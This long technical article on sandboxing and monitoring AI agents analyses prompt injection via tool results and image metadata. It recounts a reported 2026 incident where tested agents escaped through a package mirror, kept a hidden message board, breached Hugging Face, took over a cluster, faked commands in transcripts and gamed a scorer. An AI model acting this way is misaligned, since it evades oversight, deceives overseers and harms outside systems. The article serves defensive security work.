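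WebAssembly lets a runtime isolate tools without containers or a Docker socket. It is a compact instruction format that developers can compile many programming languages to. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions the runtime provides. It cannot make a system call directly, so if the runtime provides no function for opening files, the program cannot open any.

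IronClaw, one of the assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied, uses WebAssembly to isolate the tools it calls directly. These tools can read files only in the agent's workspace and can contact only listed web addresses. Tools that IronClaw reaches through an MCP server run outside WebAssembly, so these restrictions don't apply to an ordinary MCP server that a user adds.

WebAssembly suits small tools that transform text or call one web service. Its interface can be far narrower than the hundreds of system calls open to a container. But the WebAssembly runtime and the functions it provides must be trusted, and they often share a process with the agent runtime, so a flaw in them could expose that process's secrets. Many existing tool servers also depend on an ordinary operating system and would need rewriting. GitHub's gateway uses WebAssembly more narrowly, to run the guards that label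 data.

On developers' own machines, GitHub Copilot uses the operating system's native controls instead. GitHub (2026) says its local sandbox can restrict the files, network access and credentials of local tool servers, though only "where supported". An organisation can make the sandbox compulsory. The sandbox is easier to adopt than WebAssembly because existing servers can run unchanged, but on Linux it relies on the same kernel as everything else on the machine.

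### How far three kinds of failure reach

| Failure | What the attacker gains | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious tool server | Its own token, the requests it receives, its mounted files and its network access | Container isolation, a narrow token, a domain list for the server |
| A compromised gateway | Every tool call and answer, every token it holds and, with the Docker socket, the whole machine | Removing the socket, keeping tokens elsewhere |
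| An honest server that returns hostile text | Influence over anything the agent is allowed to do | Filtering the text, narrow permissions for the agent, review of its output |

**A malicious tool server.** If a developer hid malicious code in the documentation search server, the container keeps that code away from the database password and the agent's memory. The server can still copy the agent's searches and give false answers.

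This protection also depends on how the gateway starts the container. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker's gateway that let text in an image's metadata change the options for starting its container. A malicious image could use this to run code as root on the host, but only if a user chose the image or a catalogue that included it. The gateway gave the server access to the host from the start, so the server did not have to escape its container. Miggo's *CVE 2026 55887* notes that, for the same reason, the gateway's ban on gaining new privileges did not prevent the attack.

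According to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), Docker received the report on 20 May and the coordinated advisory followed on 24 June. Version 0.42.2 fixes the flaw by accepting only descriptive information from the image. Even before the fix, a socket proxy that rejected unlisted mounts would probably have prevented access to the host.

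**A compromised gateway.** An attacker could take over the gateway through a flaw in its code or by supplying a malicious gateway image. Separate containers for the tool servers then provide little protection, because the gateway carries their traffic and may hold their tokens. The attacker can make calls the agent never requested and leave them out of the gateway's log. A team can look for these calls by comparing that log with the separate records kept by the services behind the tools.

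A tool server can return hostile text even when every component works as designed. For example, the GitHub server returns an issue that contains an injected instruction, and the model follows it. Container isolation doesn't prevent this, because the server is supposed to return the issue's text.

The specification forbids one server from calling another's tools, but text from the issue server still enters the model's message list and can influence the next call to the database server. Pirch and colleagues found that all four assistants they studied put the results of different tools into one shared context. The leak Levi demonstrated for Noma Labs in *GitLost* also began with a public issue.

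Docker's AI assistant, Ask Gordon, had a similar weakness. ThaiCERT's *Docker Users Urged to Update Immediately* (2026) reports that when a user asked about a malicious image, the assistant could pass instructions hidden in the image's metadata to the MCP Gateway. Noma Labs found that this could let an attacker steal data or run commands. The flaw GitLab describes also began with image metadata, but the gateway's own code misread it, so Docker could fix the problem by ignoring the dangerous fields. Ask Gordon can't simply ignore an image's description, because it has to read it to answer questions about the image.

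Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context that contains only the data it needs, with labels that record where the data came from. None of the four assistants deliberately did this. Separate contexts would prevent a stranger's comment from directly influencing an unrelated database query. But an agent fixing a bug that a stranger reported has to use the report to decide which files to read and which tests to run, so the stranger's text still influences what the agent does.

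## Working out what is lost when a layer fails

An attacker who controls a tool server normally gains one token and the requests sent to that server, but an attacker who controls a gateway with the Docker socket gains the whole machine. To predict how far a failure will spread, a reviewer can assume that an attacker controls each component in turn and ask which protections still work. Those protections are *independent controls* relative to that component. A control can be independent of one component but not another. For example, the gateway's tool list still works after an attacker takes over a tool server, but not after an attacker takes over the kernel.

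### What control of the kernel gives an attacker

An attacker who controls a kernel can change the memory, rules and logs of every program running on it. The attacker can read the gateway's tokens and rewrite a program while it runs. For instance, they could make Squid accept every domain while its configuration file still showed the original list.

The kernel's own restrictions are just as exposed, because the attacker can edit their data in kernel memory or skip the code that acts on it.

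An attacker who controls the kernel can drop or alter log entries, because programs need the kernel to write to a disk or send data. Only log entries copied to another machine before the takeover remain reliable. A health check that runs on the compromised machine is also unreliable, because the attacker can make it report success.

Some kernel flaws give an attacker much less than full control. A flaw may only let them crash the machine, or read memory without changing it. A reviewer should still plan for full control, since attackers often combine several small flaws.

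GitHub says the protections above a failed kernel "may not hold", which is more accurate than saying they all fail. The argument covers only what that kernel enforces or stores, and three of the eight protections in the dependency table operate on other machines.

### What other machines can still enforce

If an attacker controls the kernel of the runner that investigates the failing tests, GitHub's servers still prevent a read-only token from changing the repository. But they cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from the job's, so the attacker can do everything the token permits. The attacker can also combine all the credentials on the machine, perhaps reading private code with one and sending it out with another.

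A network gateway on another machine can also survive. The attacker can send it any traffic but cannot edit its list of permitted destinations. This works only if there is no other route out and the runner has no credentials for administering the gateway. Agentic Workflows has no such gateway by default, because Squid runs on the same virtual machine as the agent. GitHub's security roadmap for Actions (2026) planned a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, where root on the runner could not delete its rules. Owners should check that it is available for their runners before relying on it.

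GitHub's write job runs later on a fresh machine with its own kernel, so it would still limit the number, format and target of the agent's requests. But its input comes from the compromised runner, so the attacker can write new requests, replace the proposed code and report that all the tests passed. They can also skip redacting secrets, because that step runs in the agent's job. If the agent's job also supplies the detection model's copy of the original prompt, the attacker can rewrite it to make a malicious change look like what the owner wanted.

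Later stages are most useful when they recheck the data without relying on anything the runner reported. GitHub lets owners add ordinary scanners to the detection job, such as TruffleHog, which searches for secrets, and Semgrep, which searches code for dangerous patterns. These scanners still run even if an attacker takes over the agent's runner. An owner can also repeat the tests on a clean machine, which should have no credentials in case the proposed code is malicious. A person reviewing the change on GitHub's website sees the code that the write job submitted, but the explanation beside it may be false.

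### Failures of each component

The following table applies this reasoning to GitHub's default design. The last column is for an attacker who controls only the component in that row and anything they can take over from it.

| Component under the attacker's control | What is lost | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Its token, the accuracy of its answers | Other servers' tokens, the agent's domain list, staged writing to GitHub |
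| Gateway without the Docker socket | Tool list, guard policies, tokens it holds, the accuracy of all tool answers | Model provider's key, the agent's domain list, checks in later jobs |
| Gateway with the Docker socket | Everything that the runner enforces | The same as for the runner's kernel |
| Squid | Domain list, record of destinations, probably the privacy of tool calls | Keys and tokens stored in other containers, checks in later jobs |
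| Runner's kernel | Everything that the runner enforces | Token permissions, checks in later jobs, human approval, separation from other virtual machines |
| Hypervisor | Every virtual machine on the same physical machine | Services and jobs on other physical machines |

The damage a tool server can do depends mostly on what its token allows. GitHub's system stages writes to GitHub, but if an owner adds a database server whose token can delete records, that server can delete them immediately. Container isolation does not prevent this, because the database accepts the token wherever the request comes from.

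A compromised gateway can also add or change staged write requests, because the agent's calls to the safe-outputs server pass through it. The write job's limits still apply, so an owner who permits one pull request per run will get at most one malicious pull request per run.

If Squid fails, the system loses more than enforcement of the domain list. The agent's tool calls reach the gateway through Squid on port 80, which normally carries unencrypted traffic, so an attacker who controls Squid could probably read and alter them. Requests to the model provider also pass through Squid, but the API proxy encrypts them first, so the provider's key should remain secret.

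An attacker who controls the runner's kernel can also use the job's identity. If the job is allowed to request signed OIDC tokens from GitHub, the attacker can request them too. These tokens will have genuine signatures and name the right repository and workflow, so they will pass a remote tool server's checks on those details. The checks don't show who controlled the machine when the token was requested.

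A hypervisor failure can expose other virtual machines on the same physical machine. On a hosted service, that could include other customers' jobs. It could also include a later job of the same workflow, if that job ran on the same machine, and the attacker might then capture the write token. If a builder runs the agent and the helpers in separate virtual machines on one computer, the failure compromises both. Airlock is an exception because its designers assumed a hostile hypervisor.

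### The arithmetic of a shared kernel

An example with invented probabilities shows how much protection can be lost when filters share a dependence. Suppose an attempt to send out a secret has to pass three filters, each of which misses 5 per cent of such attempts. If the filters fail independently, all three miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 of attempts, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose that all three filters run on one kernel, which an attacker takes over 1 per cent of the time. When the kernel falls, so do the filters. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the filters may still fail by themselves:

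0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

In total, about 1.01 per cent of attempts get through, which is 81 times the figure for independent filters. Almost all of this comes from the kernel, so adding a fourth filter on the same machine would reduce the total only to 1.00 per cent. If the fourth filter runs on another machine and also misses 5 per cent of attempts, the total falls to 0.0101 × 0.05, or about 0.05 per cent, which is one-twentieth of the total with the filter on the same machine.

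This improvement depends on the fourth filter failing independently of the kernel. An attacker skilled enough to take over the kernel may also be better than average at defeating the remote filter. In the table, the filter still misses 5 per cent of attempts when the kernel is intact.

| How often the remote filter fails once the kernel has fallen | Total |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent (independent) | 0.05 per cent |
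| 50 per cent | 0.50 per cent |
| Always | 1.00 per cent |

The remote filter in the last row adds almost no protection, even though it is on separate hardware, because its administrator password is on the agent's machine. Two filters can also fail together because they run the same version of Squid or because somebody copied the same mistaken domain list to both.

The chance of a complete failure also grows with the number of runs. At 0.05 per cent per run, a thousand independent runs would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. If agents can tell each other what worked, the runs are no longer independent, because one agent's success can be enough for all of them. Nobody knows the true failure rates for an agent runtime, so these calculations are better for comparing designs than for predicting incidents.

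### The boundaries around OpenAI's evaluations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and published a technical report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside review based on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The review covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, so the account of the takeover comes from OpenAI.

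The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards its products use to block dangerous hacking. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI gave each run its own containers inside a virtual machine and controlled network access separately from the containers. The agents had no direct internet access. The only intended opening was a *package mirror*, an internal server that fetches software packages from public sites and keeps copies. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory software for this.

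The mirror was in effect a privileged helper, because it could reach the internet when the agents could not and it handled their requests throughout every run. Many workloads also shared one instance of it and one credential. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all had access to the same Artifactory server. Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see which packages other agents were installing.

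The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

The mirror had already failed several times before the attack on Hugging Face.

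| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the mirror asking other agents for a file | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the mirror | Around this time, an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the mirror | None until July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning of the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
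| 4 July | The mirror stops working under the agents' activity | The next day, responders discover the takeover and shut the mirror down |
| 7 July | | Testing resumes with a rebuilt mirror |

The responders on 27 June understood that the agents were using the mirror both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. But OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or see its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

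The July repairs addressed the takeover of the mirror. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. But the mirror still connected to the internet and served many agents at once. Agents reached the internet through it again about 47 hours after the rebuilt version came online. They also restored the message board, using only the permissions needed to install packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

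OpenAI now monitors agents' written reasoning, but the monitor was not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor knowing what had happened.

### A refusal on 9 July, and the way around it

On 9 July, an agent gained root access in the virtual machine beneath its container. A second agent did the same that night and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out by exploiting flaws in the mirror.

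The refusal is a good example of an independent control working. The agent had taken over the machine around its container, but the network controls still worked because they did not depend on that container. However, they failed to contain the agent because they allowed traffic to the mirror, which could connect to places the agent could not.

Other agents had reached the internet through the mirror on 8 July, before the first agent became root in its virtual machine, so a stronger sandbox would not have closed this route. A microVM could have made it harder to gain root outside the container, but the mirror would have accepted the same requests from inside the microVM.

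The agents also replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's store with one of their own. Another test that requested that image could have run the agents' code in a container they had not broken into. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A test that identified the image by a hash of its contents would have rejected the substitute, even though the agents controlled the mirror.

### What held at Hugging Face and Modal

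Between 10 and 13 July, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on public websites and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, gained root on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to one group of machines.

Some limits on credentials worked even there. One agent obtained temporary credentials from a compromised worker and used them to read information about that worker, but Hugging Face's servers rejected its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The narrow credentials limited what that agent could get from one compromised worker, but they did not stop the attack as a whole, because other agents found stronger ones.

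The agents also became root in a container that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service. Modal says that its platform and isolation remained intact. However, the container could connect to the internet, and the agents used it to relay their attack on Hugging Face. Isolation protected Modal and its other customers, but not the systems that the container could reach over the network.

### Control of a cluster on 19 July

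Six days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended, agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI. They used the Linux kernel's IPv6 flaw, which was already public, to break out of the container that held Artifactory and gain root on the host machine. From there they moved through connected systems and gained administrator access to the cluster. This takeover was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face.

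SIRP's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) says the flaw was published on 4 July, 15 days before the escape, and describes the flaw as resolved. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA later added it to a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, dates the announcement to late August. A team that waited for that announcement would have patched more than a month after the escape.

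The container that failed belonged to a helper, and the machine beneath it had connections that an agent's machine should not have. The order of events, in Coordinated Universal Time, also matters:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports unusual activity by the mirror's accounts |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud service |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on the machine beneath the mirror |
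| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The alert came almost four hours before the kernel escape, but the response was too slow to prevent it. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents disabled the tool, but a system should not be able to access credentials for the tool that monitors it.

OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that a group of agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite". This is good advice, but agents can defeat the controls one at a time if each success leaves something behind for later runs. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the mirror used to sign administrators' login tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the material in the mirror's storage and used it to become administrators again. To prevent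 this, a builder has to erase shared storage between runs and replace any key that an attacker might have read.

### The failed and surviving controls

| Control | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containers around the agents | Two agents gained root in the virtual machines beneath them | Failed |
| Outbound network controls | Refused a direct connection after one of those takeovers | Held, but agents went around them |
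| Package mirror | Agents used it to reach the internet and took administrator control of it | Failed |
| Separation between agents | About 1,200 agents shared a message board | Failed |
| Container around the mirror | Agents escaped through a public kernel flaw | Failed |
| Cluster permissions | Agents became administrators | Failed |
| Network and account monitoring | Raised alerts on 27 June and 19 July | Worked, but the responses were too weak or too late |
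| Modal's isolation | Agents became root in one customer's container | Held, according to Modal |

Most of the failures involved the mirror, which gave agents a route to the internet, a place to exchange messages and, eventually, a way into the cluster. Agents could reach it through the containers, virtual machines and network controls, which a diagram of the original design would have shown as separate layers.

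The agents' own records may be less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both could be true, because an unaltered log can still contain a false description of a command. A log of the resulting network traffic, made by another machine, would be harder to fake.

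### How OpenAI redesigned its isolation

In its immediate response on 20 July, OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in this research environment, initially blocked all outbound connections, and then removed Artifactory from the environment. It also rebuilt the compromised cluster.

OpenAI's longer-term design assumes that an attacker may control any single workload, supporting service or machine. High-risk workloads run in virtual machines and may not access the internet, either directly or through another service. They may use only a store of cached web content for particular tasks. Separate network controls operate at the sandbox and at the cluster. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the aim is that taking over one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

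OpenAI's changes address the actual failure much better than microVMs alone would. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that workloads can still reach, to keep another helper from becoming a way out. The main uncertainty is how independent the two sets of network controls are. Cluster-level rules protect against an agent that takes over its sandbox, but if a cluster administrator could change those rules, they would not protect against an agent that administers the cluster, as some did on 19 July. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. For the strongest protection, the final gateway should be outside the cluster and accept no administrator credentials stored in the cluster.

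SecurityWeek reports that the changes also followed internal tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. The redesign therefore had to contain agents more capable than those that had escaped in July.

The early changes did not stop a research model from getting out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in DNS filtering. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped training again to improve its security. Like the mirror, DNS is a supporting service that designers can easily forget when they list the ways a model could escape.

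OpenAI then disconnected its training environments from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes this "offline world" and several layers of isolation around it. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated, so even a hardened virtual machine needs an independent control outside it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, accordingly treats sandboxing as one defence among several, alongside training models to behave safely, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring.

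## Testing, patching and monitoring the boundaries in use

OpenAI found weaknesses in its rebuilt isolation by having its strongest models attack it. Few teams can do that every week, but any team can write short tests for the protections it relies on and run them automatically. These tests are necessary because a runtime keeps changing, such as when someone permits another domain, Docker releases an update, or a new tool server needs access to a directory.

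### Tests that can fail

The promise that an agent's container cannot reach an unlisted address is testable, because a single request that arrives would prove it false. No particular result would contradict a promise that the agent is "securely isolated", so nobody can test it.

| Property | Test | Result if the protection works | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach an unlisted address | Send a request from the agent's container to a server the team runs | Nothing arrives | Every start-up |
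| The agent cannot control Docker | Try to connect to Docker's socket from the agent's container | No connection | Every start-up |
| The agent cannot see a tool server's token | Give the tool server a fake token and search the agent's files, environment variables and /proc for it | No match | Every build, and after changes to mounts or tokens |
| The write job enforces its limits | Request one more pull request than the owners permit | The job rejects the requests | Every build, and after changes to the workflow |
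| The runtime logs sensitive actions | Read a planted environment variable from the agent's container | A log entry appears | Every build |
| A job cannot read an earlier job's data | Write a random string to disk, end the job and search the disk from the next job | No match | After changes to storage or clean-up |
| Loss of monitoring raises an alarm | Stop the program that sends the logs | An alarm on the receiving machine | Monthly, and after changes to monitoring |

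Testing for leftover data is easy to forget. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that a flaw in its container service could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk. Outside researchers found the flaw.

A broken test can pass for years. To check the test, a team can switch off the protection in a disposable environment and confirm that the test fails.

Boundary tests can be quick enough to run after every change to the kernel, Docker, a helper image or the configuration. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source runtime that gives each agent job its own microVM. Its 13 boundary checks take 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and boot the machine. They confirm, for example, that the microVM has no network interface and cannot reach a cloud provider's metadata service. Running all 13 before every job would add a third to the average 86-second task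 that Abdollahi and colleagues measured. The start-up tests should therefore take only a second or two, and the agent should not start if one fails.

A passed test shows only that the tested route is closed. On 6 July, OpenAI's rebuilt package mirror rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents got out by another route 35 hours later, when a test for the old flaw would still have passed.

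Finding new ways out of a sandbox takes persistence, and models can now be as persistent as a human attacker. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. On a smaller scale, the chief technology officer of the cloud company Vercel had an open-weight model without safeguards attack the company's sandbox. Vercel (2026) reports that the model did not escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas and wrote a program to bombard the sandbox with unusual input. When a model does find a way out, the team can add that route to the automatic tests.

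### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

Vercel also invited outside researchers to break its sandbox, which runs code for customers and their agents. From 18 August to 1 September 2026, it offered up to $1 million in total. Each customer's code runs in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and a firewall on the host controls the microVM's connections. The rules were specific about what counted:

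- Vercel would pay for reaching the host, for reading, altering or crashing another customer's sandbox, and for getting past the firewall or stealing the credentials it holds.
- It would not pay for a container escape that reached only the microVM's own kernel, because it does not treat the container as a security boundary.
- Researchers had to demonstrate the break on a running sandbox. An argument from the source code was not enough.
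- Payments ranged from $1,000 for a low-severity finding to $50,000 for reading or changing another customer's data.

Customers can learn from such rules what a company is prepared to defend. Here the rules imply that two programs that must not read each other's data need separate sandboxes, not just separate containers in one sandbox.

Vercel's final tally included one finding of critical severity, according to *PwnEscape* (Yibelo, 2026). Yibelo's team at the security firm pwn.ai found the underlying flaw within three days. The flaw, in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, let a program in a microVM read pieces of the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed this leak on its live service. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host and gained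 administrator control of it. Vercel says no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. Yibelo's team separately reported a way past the network restrictions.

Kernel developers fixed the memory flaw by adding a check in five places. The fix is deliberately partial, and its author calls it "a defence in depth measure", so operators should watch for a further fix. Yibelo credits Vercel with moving quickly to protect its customers and warning other sandbox providers, whose hosts run the same kernel code.

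A prize challenge can prove that a boundary fails, because one working attack is enough, but it cannot prove that a boundary holds. Researchers may run out of time. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 day one results* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) lists as a failure one team's attack on OpenAI's Codex, which the team could not get working in the time allowed but which might have worked the next day. Researchers may also keep a valuable flaw for a better offer. Vercel's top payment was a fifth of the $250,000 that Google paid for an attack on its Chrome browser built the same month. In October, six weeks after Vercel's challenge closed, the security firm AIR published the flaw in Vercel's network filter that Smalley reported.

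The most lasting benefit of a hacker challenge is probably the tests it produces. Vercel had run an earlier challenge on its web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests to websites. *Our million dollar hacker challenge for React2Shell* counts 156 reports from 116 researchers. Vercel validated 38 of the reports, which covered 20 distinct techniques. Staff reproduced each bypass, turned it into a test case, updated the firewall's rules and deployed them worldwide. The other 118 reports still took time to assess, so a small team should run its own tests first and pay outsiders only for what those tests miss.

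### The race to install a fix

A public fix helps attackers as well as defenders, because the changed code points to the flaw. Attackers also need less time than before. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) says in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that a complete attack on Chrome used to take a team of four six to nine months. In August 2026, the security company XBOW built one in six days with AI agents.

New fixes also keep arriving. In July, AI-assisted research uncovered a Linux kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user root access (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*). OpenAI's search for kernel flaws found hundreds more in November.

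A machine's *exposure window* is the time from the public release of a fix until the machine runs the fixed code. Copying a new kernel to the disk does not close the window, because the old kernel keeps running until a restart. A fleet's window closes when every machine in it is running the fixed code.

Suppose a company has 300 machines that run agents:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Machines still exposed |
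|---|---|---|
| 2 November | The fix appears in the kernel's public source code | 300 |
| 4 November | The Linux distribution releases an update, and the team restarts 30 machines to try it | 270 |
| 6 November | The team restarts 210 more | 60 |
| 9 November | The team restarts 50 more | 10 |
| 20 November | The last ten machines finish their long jobs and restart | 0 |

The average machine is exposed for 4.8 days, but the fleet takes 18 days to patch fully. If attackers have a working exploit after six days, on 8 November, the machines patched by then are safe from it. Of the other 60, 50 are exposed to the exploit for one day each and the last ten for 12 days each, a total of 170 machine-days. Restarting the first 240 machines sooner would not reduce that total, but restarting the last ten on 9 November with the others would cut it to 60. A team that reports only its average patching time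 would not see this difference.

The window also leaves out the time before a fix is public. Yibelo's team found its flaw in August. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), Vercel's chief executive said on 3 October that the challenge had uncovered an unpatched flaw in KVM, but as of 5 October the company had not released the affected kernel versions or any patch details. The flaw turned out to be in the networking code, not KVM. Operators who read the announcement could not have known what to install and had to rely on whatever protections did not depend on the host's kernel.

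There are three common ways to shorten the window:

| Method | When the fix takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live patching | As soon as the patch loads, without a restart | Covers only some fixes |
| Short-lived machines | When each old machine's job ends | Does not update the host underneath |
| Rebuilt images | When a machine starts from the new image | Machines already running keep the old code |

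*Live patching* replaces individual functions in a running kernel. It would suit the ten machines with long jobs, if someone has prepared a patch for that exact kernel version. It is harder to use when a fix changes how the kernel arranges its data, and it doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

Limiting each machine's lifetime prevents a few from running a vulnerable kernel long after a fix is ready. If every machine in the example lasted at most six hours and the team had a new image ready at noon on 4 November, the last vulnerable machine would be gone by 18:00. But this works only for the kernel inside the short-lived machine. In Vercel's case the flaw was in the host's kernel, so replacing the microVMs, however often, would not have fixed it. To patch a host, the operator has to stop sending it jobs, wait for the current ones to end and restart it with a new kernel. GitHub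 does this for its hosted runners, but owners of self-hosted runners have to do it themselves.

The other two methods also depend on rebuilt images, because a machine patched while running loses the patch if it restarts from an old image.

### Pinning images without missing their fixes

The firewall, gateway, API proxy and tool servers arrive as container images that need fixes too. Pinning an image to its hash guarantees that every run uses the same bytes, and checking its signature shows whose key signed them, but neither makes the code safe. Pinning also blocks good updates along with bad ones, so a team that never updates its pins will end up running code with known flaws.

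The remedy is a routine for changing the pin:

1. An automated job notices a new release and proposes its hash.
2. The job checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher and build system.
3. It runs the boundary tests with the new image.
4. A person approves the change, and the team keeps the old hash in case it has to go back.

The same routine should cover the software beneath the containers. Tracekit Box pins its guest kernel and its copy of Firecracker by hash, and a pinned kernel becomes dangerous sooner than most helper containers do.

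Waiting a day before adopting new releases would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM version, which was online for less than two hours. But waiting a day to install a security fix leaves the system exposed for another day. It makes sense to delay ordinary updates and let a person waive the delay for an urgent fix after reading what changed.

### Keeping logs where the agent's kernel cannot change them

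Some attacks will succeed before the patch is installed, and investigators will then depend on the logs. An attacker who controls the kernel can alter or erase any log entry that has not yet left the machine, so the machine should send each entry immediately to a store where it can add entries but not change or delete them.

The alarms should also run on the receiving machine, because an attacker can stop a compromised machine from sending them. The receiver can raise an alarm when regular messages stop arriving, and numbering the entries reveals any gaps. Neither measure exposes plausible false entries that the attacker sends after taking over the machine.

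GitHub logs activity at each trust boundary in Agentic Workflows. The firewall records destinations, the API proxy records details of model requests, and the gateway and tool servers record tool calls. Extra instrumentation in the agent's container records sensitive actions such as reading environment variables. Together, these logs let an investigator trace a run from the tool result that contained an injected instruction to the connection the agent then tried to make. But the helpers share the runner's kernel with the agent, so their logs also need copying off the runner.

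Tracekit Box moves the recording out of the agent's virtual machine. The microVM has no network card, and its only links to the outside are a few narrow channels to a program on the host. When the agent wants to connect to a website, the request goes through these steps:

1. The request travels over one of the channels to a proxy on the host.
2. The proxy refuses private addresses and the cloud metadata service immediately.
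3. A separate program, the *signer*, decides whether to allow the connection and signs a record of its decision. A site that isn't on the list also needs a person's approval within two minutes.
4. The proxy makes the connection and adds a real credential if the site is one that the credential is for.

The signer makes similar decisions about commands sent into the microVM and about each file the agent proposes to change in the user's project. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so altering a record later breaks the chain. At the end, the system exports the records as a file that anyone can check without contacting the operator. One demonstration run produced 102 signed records. The system does not run if the signer is unavailable, and it stops the microVM if it cannot save an essential record.

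| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Tracekit Box |
|---|---|---|
| Where the recording happens | Helpers and agent container on one virtual machine | Host, outside the agent's virtual machine |
| After a takeover of the agent's kernel | Entries already copied elsewhere remain reliable | The whole record remains reliable |
| How an investigator detects alterations | Comparison with copies or other services' records | Signatures and the chain of hashes |
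| Actions inside the agent's environment | Some sensitive actions | Only commands sent from the host |

Ghosh acknowledges the limits of this early version. The signer runs on the same host as the microVM, so an attacker who escapes to the host and becomes root could take the signing key. Firecracker also runs without its jailer, which makes such an escape more damaging. Tracekit, the underlying signing software, can have a witness on another machine countersign the record, and builders worried about escapes should use one. The microVM has no network card, though, which would probably have protected the host from Yibelo's attack, since that attack needed network packets from inside the microVM.

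A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record, but it doesn't show that the agent behaved well. For most encrypted connections, Tracekit Box, like Squid, records only the destination. Most teams would gain more from sending GitHub's existing logs to a separate store than from signing them. Signing is worthwhile when a customer or auditor has no reason to trust the operator.

### Alerts with a deadline

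Logs help only if someone acts on them. Since its slow responses in June and July 2026, OpenAI has set time limits:

- **Notification.** Monitors examine agents' reasoning and tool calls. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- **Pause.** If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they have to pause the activity.
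- **Halt.** A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

If every step takes the maximum time, output stops about 61 minutes after the activity surfaces. With a 30-minute deadline on 19 July, responders would have had to pause the agents by 12:34, about five hours before they began to stop the runs and two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

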